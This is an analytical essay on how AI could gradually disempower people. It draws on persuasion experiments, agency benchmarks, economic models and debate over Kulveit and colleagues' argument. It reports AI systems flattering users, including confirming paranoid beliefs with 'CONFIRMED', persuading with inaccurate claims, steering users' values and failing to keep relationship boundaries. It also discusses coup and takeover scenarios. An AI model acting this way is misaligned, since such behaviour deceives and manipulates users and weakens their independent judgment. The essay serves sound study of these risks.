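Assistants differ in how readily they accept such requests. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, leaving users' values alone, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. For each behaviour, an AI wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another AI marked the replies. Average scores ranged from 24 per cent for clarifying questions to 42 per cent for leaving values alone.

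No developer did best at everything. When users asked a model to make a major life decision for them, Anthropic's models scored an average of 60 per cent for handing the decision back, compared with 26 for OpenAI's and 18 for xAI's. But Anthropic's models did worst at not trying to change users' values, scoring 25 per cent compared with 56 for Meta's. In that test, users with odd priorities, such as a love of palindromes, had to choose between that priority and something conventional like money. Models lost marks for steering them towards the conventional option, though people would disagree about whether that is manipulation or sensible, friendly advice.

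The scores measure what models do in a single reply, not how they affect people. The newest models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were from 2025, so current assistants may behave differently. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a test that uses longer, more realistic conversations.

### AI against expert persuaders

Experiments on persuasion give much firmer evidence that AI can change minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with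 an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard. The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics, and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved people compared with the control, and how many more AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
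| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place, but they matched its persuasiveness only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made around 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when limited. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

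In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinion faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. One conversation with an unfamiliar AI or person therefore does little to change someone's aims permanently. However, the experiments didn't test whether the effects add up over the many conversations that a daily user has with an assistant. If, for example, each month's conversations moved a user by 2 points and four fifths of the accumulated shift remained the next month, the total would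 level off at $2/(1-0.8) = 10$ points.

### Flattery and companionship

Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, differs from persuasion in that it starts with what the user already thinks. It was the most common way Claude risked distorting beliefs. In the severe cases, users suggested that colleagues or spies were persecuting them, Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and users built further suspicions on the reply. Nobody gained power over these people, and the AI had no rival aim to promote, but they lost a check on their mistakes while believing they had consulted one.

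Flattery can also affect how people treat each other. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which people became less willing to reconcile after talking to a sycophantic model about real conflicts. Anthropic reports that newer models are less sycophantic, but it doesn't expect this to solve the problem, because many users also treat the AI as an authority and accept whatever it produces.

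Some users treat the AI as a partner or therapist. About 1 in 1,200 conversations with Claude showed severe attachment, including distress at the thought of losing the AI and declarations of love. Two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, also cited by Sharma and colleagues, found no clear long-term benefit to well-being, though this isn't evidence of harm. Developers can discourage such attachments but don't always do so. When Sturgeon and colleagues had imaginary users propose a personal or professional relationship, three Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent for maintaining boundaries, while the later Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent.

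### Why closer integration could add to the influence

An assistant that remembers its user could learn which arguments work on her and when she is too tired to resist. But AI beat the debaters while knowing little about the people it was talking to, so strong persuasion doesn't require memory. Memory could also protect her. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a model that remembers her values would be less likely to distort them, because it could point out that a draft doesn't sound like her.

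Trust probably matters more. In the Claude study, signs of disempowerment were more common among users who were attached to the AI, depended on it or treated it as an authority. This correlation is the nearest thing to direct evidence that closeness increases the risk, but it doesn't show that closeness causes disempowerment. The same AI rated closeness and disempowerment from the same transcripts, so an emotional conversation may have scored highly on both.

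An integrated assistant is also present when its user makes a choice, so its influence doesn't have to last to affect that choice. Hackenburg and colleagues found no remaining effect on willingness to donate after four and a half months, but the charity had already received the donations. An assistant that speaks as someone reaches for a product or opens a ballot paper needs to sway them for only a few seconds. But an assistant in an earpiece can't speak 294 words in a second, so it might lose much of the advantage that AI had in writing.

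The effects could spread from individuals to institutions. Sharma and colleagues expect human-AI teams to outcompete people working alone before fully autonomous AI does. If the work of those teams departs from their human members' values, more and more of the economy and culture will depart from those values too, even though people took part in all of it.

### A one-point nudge in a referendum

Suppose a country votes on a law that would make AI companies let users take their data to a competitor. Of 15 million voters, 50.5 per cent would vote yes if nobody consulted an AI, which is a majority of 150,000. Ten million of them use the same assistant. When they ask about the law, it describes the security risks first and spends slightly longer on them than on the benefits. This moves one user in a hundred, or 100,000 people, from yes to no, and the law fails by 50,000 votes.

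The assistant determined the election result, though almost nothing happened to any one user. Ninety-nine in a hundred voted as they would have anyway, and the other heard only true statements and could give a sensible reason for her vote. The company may not have intended the slant, which could have come from the assistant's training data.

The outcome depends on everyone using the same assistant. If the ten million were split evenly among 1,000 assistants, each with an equally strong slant in a random direction, most of the slants would cancel out. The net effect would typically be about 3,000 votes, far too few to change the result. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign could use the best AI, the companies that make it could tilt the contest by choosing which positions it will argue for.

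The one-point shift is an assumption, and real voters would also hear from campaigners, newspapers and each other. But an effect that small would be hard to detect. An experiment would need about 39,000 voters with the assistant and as many without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance. It would be easier for an auditor to ask the assistant about the law thousands of times and look for a slant in the answers.

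Nobody could identify the 100,000 people who changed their votes, so nobody could ask them whether they endorse the change. But one could still ask all ten million people whether they accept an assistant that answers this way about a law its maker opposes.

### Friends, books and false beliefs

One objection is that people have always shaped each other's aims. A friend talks someone out of a bad marriage, a novel turns a reader into a pacifist, and advertisers spend heavily to make people want things. If these influences don't amount to disempowerment, influence from an AI need not either. The referendum suggests the reply that friends and novels pull people in many directions, while a dominant assistant could pull millions in the same one. Television and social media have some of the same power, though, so the difference is partly one of degree.

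AI can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In a 2024 trial by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. Many of those people would probably endorse the change if they learned that the AI had answered them with accurate evidence. But Costello and other colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Audiences are bad at noticing false claims, so whether AI makes their beliefs more accurate depends heavily on what developers train it to do and how customers instruct it.

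An assistant can help someone reflect without steering her toward a conclusion. Sharma and colleagues classify a conversation as posing no risk to a user's value judgements if the AI offers several perspectives and helps her work out what she cares about. A woman who talks over a career change in this way may end up with different aims that are more fully her own.

### Developing together or being captured

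Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, argue that human values should change along with AI. They think a superintelligence would have no good reason to keep to conventional human values, so people and AI should shape a common set. People would retain the final decision, and developers would give AI empathy and a sense of self while they can still control it. Zeng and colleagues concede that nothing would guarantee harmony.

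The proposal's starting point is sound, since people once defended slavery and an AI that had locked in the values of that time would have done great harm. But keeping the final decision protects people less if the AI has helped form the values they use to decide. Zeng and colleagues offer no way to tell a change that people should welcome from one that merely suits the AI or its maker.

One principle they propose is that humans should respect the privacy of AI. Suppose two countries adopt it and forbid inspectors from reading an AI's internal records. In the first, people reach this view after a long public debate in which assistants from rival suppliers argue both sides and some citizens who use no assistant take part. The law lapses after five years unless voters renew it. In the second, everybody uses the same assistant. For years it has described inspection as intrusive, and people have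 gradually come to feel that way too.

Voters in both countries hold the same value equally sincerely. The first country has people outside the influence who can judge it, and a date on which to reconsider. If the vote there had gone the other way, AI developers would have had to accept inspection, so either side might have had to adapt. In the second country only the humans changed, and their new value stops them from finding out why. The endorsement test requires learning how a change came about, so people have the most reason to suspect capture when a new value makes that harder.

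## Whether people keep power only while they are needed

People who keep their skills and their own values could still lose power if nobody needed what they do. A government that ignored its citizens today would soon run short of taxes, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people largely because of needs like these, and that AI could remove them. Their argument has six claims:

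1. Economies, cultures and states now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on their side through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and through the systems' reliance on human work and thought.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both of these weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
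5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, humanity will probably end up disempowered, perhaps for good.

The second claim is about implicit alignment, the tendency of economies and states to serve people because they need people's work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think its importance is easy to miss because nobody has seen a society without it.

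A woman buying a coffee depends on farmers, lorry drivers and baristas. They serve her because she pays, and she can pay because somebody buys her work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did everyone's work, coffee might be cheaper to produce, but she would have no wage to buy it with. Strikes would also give workers little leverage, because employers would no longer need their labour. People could begin to lose power before AI does all the work, because firms and students have little reason to invest in skills that they expect AI to take over.

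Ideas have needed people to sustain them, which has limited how harmful they can become, because a belief that ruined its holders tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, spread and read material could keep such a belief going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", a volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. This is weak evidence that culture can continue without people, since people spread Sydney because they found it entertaining.

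States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and keep order. Rulers who wanted productive workers had a reason to build schools, and Kulveit and colleagues credit this with helping to turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies two generations later. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders. A state that taxed AI companies' profits and used AI for surveillance and policing would depend much less on its citizens.

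### Oil-funded states

Some states already live on money their citizens don't produce. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the usual example is a government funded by oil. Such a government hardly taxes its citizens, so they take less part in politics, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by AI profits to behave similarly.

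The comparison may understate the danger, because an oil-funded ruler still needs human police officers and an AI-funded one might not. But oil money doesn't always weaken democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it still is one. This suggests that institutions are more likely to survive such wealth if they are already strong when it arrives. Most Norwegians work and pay taxes, though, so Norway doesn't show what would happen if a state needed neither their work nor their taxes.

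Redistribution would help people who had lost their wages, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also reverse who depends on whom for money. Today the state needs money from its citizens. If most citizens lost their wages and lived on state payments, the state would depend less on them, while they would depend on it for money that it could threaten to withhold.

### When a partner becomes optional

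If people have power because institutions need them, a close partnership with AI protects people as long as it keeps them necessary. An electricity grid operator whose AI can't produce a safe schedule without engineers has to pay, train and listen to them. If the AI improves until it can, the engineers may still approve the same drafts, but only because of a law, habit or the operator's goodwill. How closely they work with the AI doesn't show whether they are still needed. The trials in which AI alone diagnosed patients better than doctors using it suggest that people may already be unnecessary for some tasks.

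Being needed is also not enough to give people power if they can't refuse to cooperate. Plantation owners needed the people they enslaved, who had very little power because the owners used violence to stop them from leaving or refusing to work. Kulveit and colleagues compare disempowered humans to cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the systems that feed and house them. The farm needs its cattle, but this gives them no power because they can't withhold what it needs.

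Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell augmentation from displacement among the questions that need research. One partial test is how much would be lost if the people withdrew.

### Labour's share when AI grows a hundredfold

A standard economic formula shows what this test would measure. Suppose an economy produces output $Y$ from human labour $L$ and AI $A$, with equal weight on each:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}A^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

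The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily firms can replace labour with AI, or AI with labour. If AI becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, firms use $\sigma$ per cent more AI per worker. The elasticity is near zero for left and right shoes, because extra left shoes can't make up for missing right ones, and very high for two brands of petrol. When $\sigma$ is 1, the formula becomes $Y = \sqrt{LA}$.

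If competition makes firms pay for labour and AI according to what a little more of each would add to output, labour's share of income is

$$\frac{L^{\rho}}{L^{\rho} + A^{\rho}}.$$

$L$ and $A$ both start at 1, so output is 1 and labour receives half of it at any elasticity. AI then grows to 100 while labour stays at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, $\rho$ is $-1$ and labour's share is $1/(1 + 0.01)$, or 99 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the share is $1/(1 + 10)$, or 9 per cent. The last column of the table shows how much output would fall if everybody stopped working.

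| Elasticity | Output | Labour's share | Labour's income | Output lost in a total strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 99% | 1.96 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 5 | 100% |
| 2 | 30.25 | 9% | 2.75 | 17% |

When the elasticity is 0.5, AI is abundant and people are the bottleneck, so people receive nearly all the income. When it is 2, AI can do most of what people do. Workers there still earn five and a half times as much as before AI grew, and more than workers in the top row. But a total strike would now cut output by only 17 per cent, down from 75 per cent before AI grew. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for this situation, in which people become richer but easier to ignore.

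The elasticity can also change. If AI learned to do the tasks that had required people, the economy might move from the top row to the bottom row without any increase in the amount of AI. High early demand for human partners would therefore be poor evidence that people will stay necessary. Kulveit and colleagues show a scenario, inspired by work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. The formula above can't reproduce the collapse because it keeps the weights on labour and AI equal, whereas automation moves tasks from people to AI.

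Income share is an imperfect measure of power. A hundred million workers who can't organise a strike may receive 99 per cent of income and still have little influence over what the economy produces. Someone who has never worked may control a company through her shares. A citizen of an oil-funded state may receive a generous payment but have no say in how the government spends the rest. The labour share is a useful warning sign because it tends to fall as people become easier to replace, but it doesn't show who makes the decisions.

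### Mitochondria and the option of leaving

Biology has cases of much deeper dependence. More than a billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside another cell. Its descendants, the mitochondria, supply most of the energy in human cells. They can't reproduce outside the cell, and the cell can't live without them, so natural selection acts on the two together. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in 2025 that humans and AI could also become a single unit of selection as they come to depend on each other.

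Mitochondria are indispensable to human cells and have lasted for a very long time, but they have kept very little independence. A human mitochondrion has 37 genes, while its free-living ancestor probably had thousands, and genes in the cell's nucleus now direct most of what it does. A human population that became equally indispensable to a larger system might survive without directing it.

An indispensable partner can become replaceable. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe that lives in animals' guts, depended on mitochondria for hundreds of millions of years. *Monocercomonoides* gets its energy in other ways, and its lineage acquired bacterial genes that do the one essential job its mitochondria still performed. Once the lineage had this substitute, it lost its mitochondria.

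A person's leverage over a company comes from what the company would lose if she left. Suppose that she and the company's AI can earn 100 together, and that either could earn 10 alone. Cooperation adds 80, and if they split this gain equally, each ends up with 50. If the AI improves and can earn 80 alone, cooperation adds only 10, and she gets 15. If she has also lost the skills to earn anything by herself, cooperation adds 20, but she starts from nothing and gets only 10. She then depends on the partnership more than before but gets less from it.

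The comparison with mitochondria fails because a mother doesn't pass her AI assistant to her children as she does her mitochondria. A company copies the assistant for millions of customers and replaces it when a better model is ready, perhaps several times before one of those customers has a child. The assistant spreads if it makes money for the company, whether or not its users' families prosper, so a person and an assistant are far from being one unit of selection.

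Even mitochondria can conflict with their hosts when the two are inherited differently. In many plants, mitochondria pass to the next generation only through seeds, and some carry genes that stop the plant from making pollen. This doesn't harm the mitochondria and can even help them, but the plant loses one of its two ways to reproduce. An AI that spreads through sales could similarly benefit from behavior that harms its users.

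Unlike mitochondria, people can also see a loss of power coming and pass laws against it. One of the main disagreements between Kulveit and colleagues and their critics is whether people would do so in time.

### Owners and voters who no longer work

Pensioners don't work, but they own shares and vote in large numbers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a related objection to the economic part of the argument. It argues that when human wages disappear, the income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among their copies might push them down to the cost of the computing power the systems run on, leaving the systems nothing to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax more than half of it and give the money to people.

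A commenter on the post objects that, by the argument about wages, no company could ever grow, because competition would push its revenue down to its costs. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend and reinvest the difference. Suppose that AI systems could own property, that people began with 90 per cent of all capital, and that both earned 10 per cent a year on what they owned. If people spent 2 per cent of their capital each year and AI systems spent nothing, the two would own equal amounts after about 120 years, or after 35 years if the AI systems earned 15 per cent. A stronger objection is to the assumption that AI systems will own anything, since a person can compete just as hard by letting an AI invest her money.

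Ownership also depends on the state. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that people who live on capital or redistribution rely heavily on the state continuing to serve them, because it has to enforce property rights and collect taxes. The post's author asked why they would rely on it more than workers do now. The answer, in another reply, was that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. People without valuable labour would have nothing to fall back on if the state failed them even once.

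*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* proposes that the state give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the income it earns each year. People would then have an income without new redistribution every year. A government would find it harder to starve its citizens by doing nothing, though it could still repeal the law.

Owners can also lose power without anyone taking their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Most people could not have just bought shares in whatever came next. A reply under the post noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. Another commenter pointed out that such legal limits restrict AI systems at least as much as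 people, so they would tend to make a few investors richer without favoring AI.

Voters face a similar difficulty. An election result has force today partly because a president who ignored it would need thousands of officials and police officers to go along. If AI systems did their work, the result's force would depend heavily on whether those systems obeyed the courts or the president. A society could build them to obey the courts, but voters would need to secure this while a president still found it hard to ignore them.

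Formal power can also outlast real power. The same *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author gives the example of Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had a large say in what their customs officers collected and could spend the money, while today's king has little to do with the office beyond its name. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way knowing what had happened to others. The monarchy's history is therefore good evidence that a title can survive without power, but poor evidence that people will give up power without noticing.

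### Whether people would fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a broader version of the commenter's point. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, their scenario treats technology as the main force in history and includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening, form movements and counter-movements, and change the course of the technology.

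Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor of inventors opening a door that people then decide whether to go through. A belief about AI can also have large effects whether or not it is true, much as a false rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. He calls the most dramatic possibility a "social singularity", a sudden break in social life that people cause because they expect very powerful AI. Different countries might then take different paths, and some might reverse course.

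Part of this criticism is unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether economies, cultures and states could keep each other in check, and they give reasons for doubt. The tobacco industry, for example, used its wealth for decades to influence both public attitudes and the government that should have regulated it. Kulveit and colleagues also propose limits on AI's role and ways to strengthen democracy. But they say little about who would organise against disempowerment or when, and their conclusion that it could become irreversible depends on that opposition failing.

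Jedlička's mechanisms make a smooth decline in human power less likely, but they don't establish that people would win a conflict. One side could end up using AI to suppress the other. Resistance could also come too late, because strikes and protests rely on the same leverage that AI would erode. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with advanced AI might predict and prevent unrest.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people can wait to act on gradual risks because they will have time to understand them and respond with the help of better AI, whereas a coup or a takeover might leave no second chance. This is a good reason to put sudden risks first if effort is scarce, but a weaker one for delaying action on gradual risks, since people may understand the problem best when they have the least power to fix it. Laws that keep people in important roles would be easier to pass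 while those people can still threaten to stop work.

### Whether a peaceful decline would be bad

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks a peaceful loss of relative power may be acceptable. Britain's share of the world economy is far smaller than it was in 1870, but its people are much richer, and few of them would trade places with their great-grandparents. Parents also lose influence to their children and usually don't see this as a disaster. If AI systems gained power through trade and law, and people lived better every decade, insisting on human dominance might mean people give up a great deal for little benefit.

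The disagreement is as much about values as about the future, because Kulveit and colleagues object to the loss of influence itself. Someone who disagrees with them still has reason to care whether people's comfort would last. Britain could defend its interests as its share fell because it kept an army, a currency and goods that other countries wanted. People whose labour, consent and resistance no longer mattered would have to rely instead on the goodwill of whoever had replaced them, or on rules that the more powerful side had some reason to keep.

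A relative loss could also become an absolute one. In the formula above, people's income rises as their share falls, because nothing they need becomes scarce. Under absolute disempowerment, necessities become scarce, and a household whose income had tripled would be worse off if the price of electricity, rent and food had risen tenfold. Barnett's view is therefore easier to accept if people keep secure rights to the resources they need and can renegotiate the bargain when it goes wrong.

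### When a few people have the best AI

Most people could lose their power even if humanity as a whole loses none. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers this more likely than everyone losing power. Once citizens' labour has no economic value, leaders and owners have less reason to look after them but still control the AI. The post's guess is that, if developers succeed in making AI do what people want, the disempowerment of all humans is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that developers failed to align.

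A small group can deliberately use AI to seize power in a coup. People can also lose power more slowly as owners replace workers and officials stop needing voters, even if nobody at the top wants this. Both cases differ from humans losing power to AI, because the AI may be perfectly obedient.

AI makes a coup easier by reducing the number of people who can refuse. Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 12 officers, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is $0.9^{12}$, about 28 per cent. If AI replaces 10 of the officers and never refuses, the chance rises to $0.9^2$, or 81 per cent. Real officers watch each other, so their choices aren't independent, but replacing them still leaves fewer people who could object.

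Symbiosis offers little protection against people losing power once they are no longer needed, and it may add to the danger. A president who works closely with excellent AI systems might need far fewer advisers, generals and civil servants. If an AI obeys its owner perfectly, the owner won't lose control to it but can more easily use it against other people. Requiring AIs to refuse illegal orders would help protect the public by limiting what owners can do. So would requiring several officials who don't owe their jobs to the same person to approve any use of force.

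*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies could lose control of AI that tells them the truth, since they are few and would have every reason to cooperate. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that a few dozen people don't really control large institutions. Leaders often serve the institution they nominally run, and its AI might be loyal to the institution too. A government's AI could then follow official procedures perfectly while ministers approved whatever it produced.

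Another reply is that leaders might give up power knowingly. A leader could accept a deal that makes her rich and powerful for a hundred years and then leaves everything to her AI. If enough of her rivals did the same, she might have to accept such a deal to keep up. This could happen, but only if her rivals would gain a lasting advantage from their deals and she couldn't reach an agreement with them. The case that ordinary people would lose power requires fewer assumptions, because it doesn't depend on the people at the top acting against their own interests.

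### What 272 experts expected

The largest recent survey to cover these risks separately gives some support to that ordering. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts estimated how much harm each risk they claimed to know about would cause over the next five years.

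One of the 24 risks was loss of human agency and autonomy. It covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that reduce human control. As a result, people may feel disempowered, be unable to shape a fulfilling life or become mentally weaker. Of the 272 experts, 127 claimed expertise in this risk. It wasn't among the five risks they rated most severe.

The experts also estimated the chance that each risk would lead to catastrophe, meaning more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable harm such as the global collapse of democracy. Assuming governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, they put the chance at 5 per cent or more for all 24 risks and above 10 per cent for five of them. Loss of agency wasn't one of the five, so its estimate was between 5 and 10 per cent.

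They were more worried about the concentration of power. They gave it an 18 per cent chance (95 per cent confidence interval: 12 to 25 per cent) of causing a catastrophe if current practices continue, and an 11 per cent chance with precautions. When all the experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most, 23.5 per cent included the concentration of power, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. One expert explained that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

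These figures are of little use for judging gradual disempowerment over several decades, because the experts looked only as far as 2030. The scale also suits sudden harm better, since deaths and financial losses are easier to picture than a slow loss of influence. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the estimates. The definition of lost agency mixes a person's feeling of helplessness with society's loss of control, so two experts could give the same number for very different reasons. The participants were also specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than other experts, and they had no proven record as forecasters.

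A low rating for the next five years also doesn't rule out a need to act during them. One participant named loss of agency as a top concern because the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes might come before 2030. The same expert feared that society would depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could switch them off to find out what had gone wrong.
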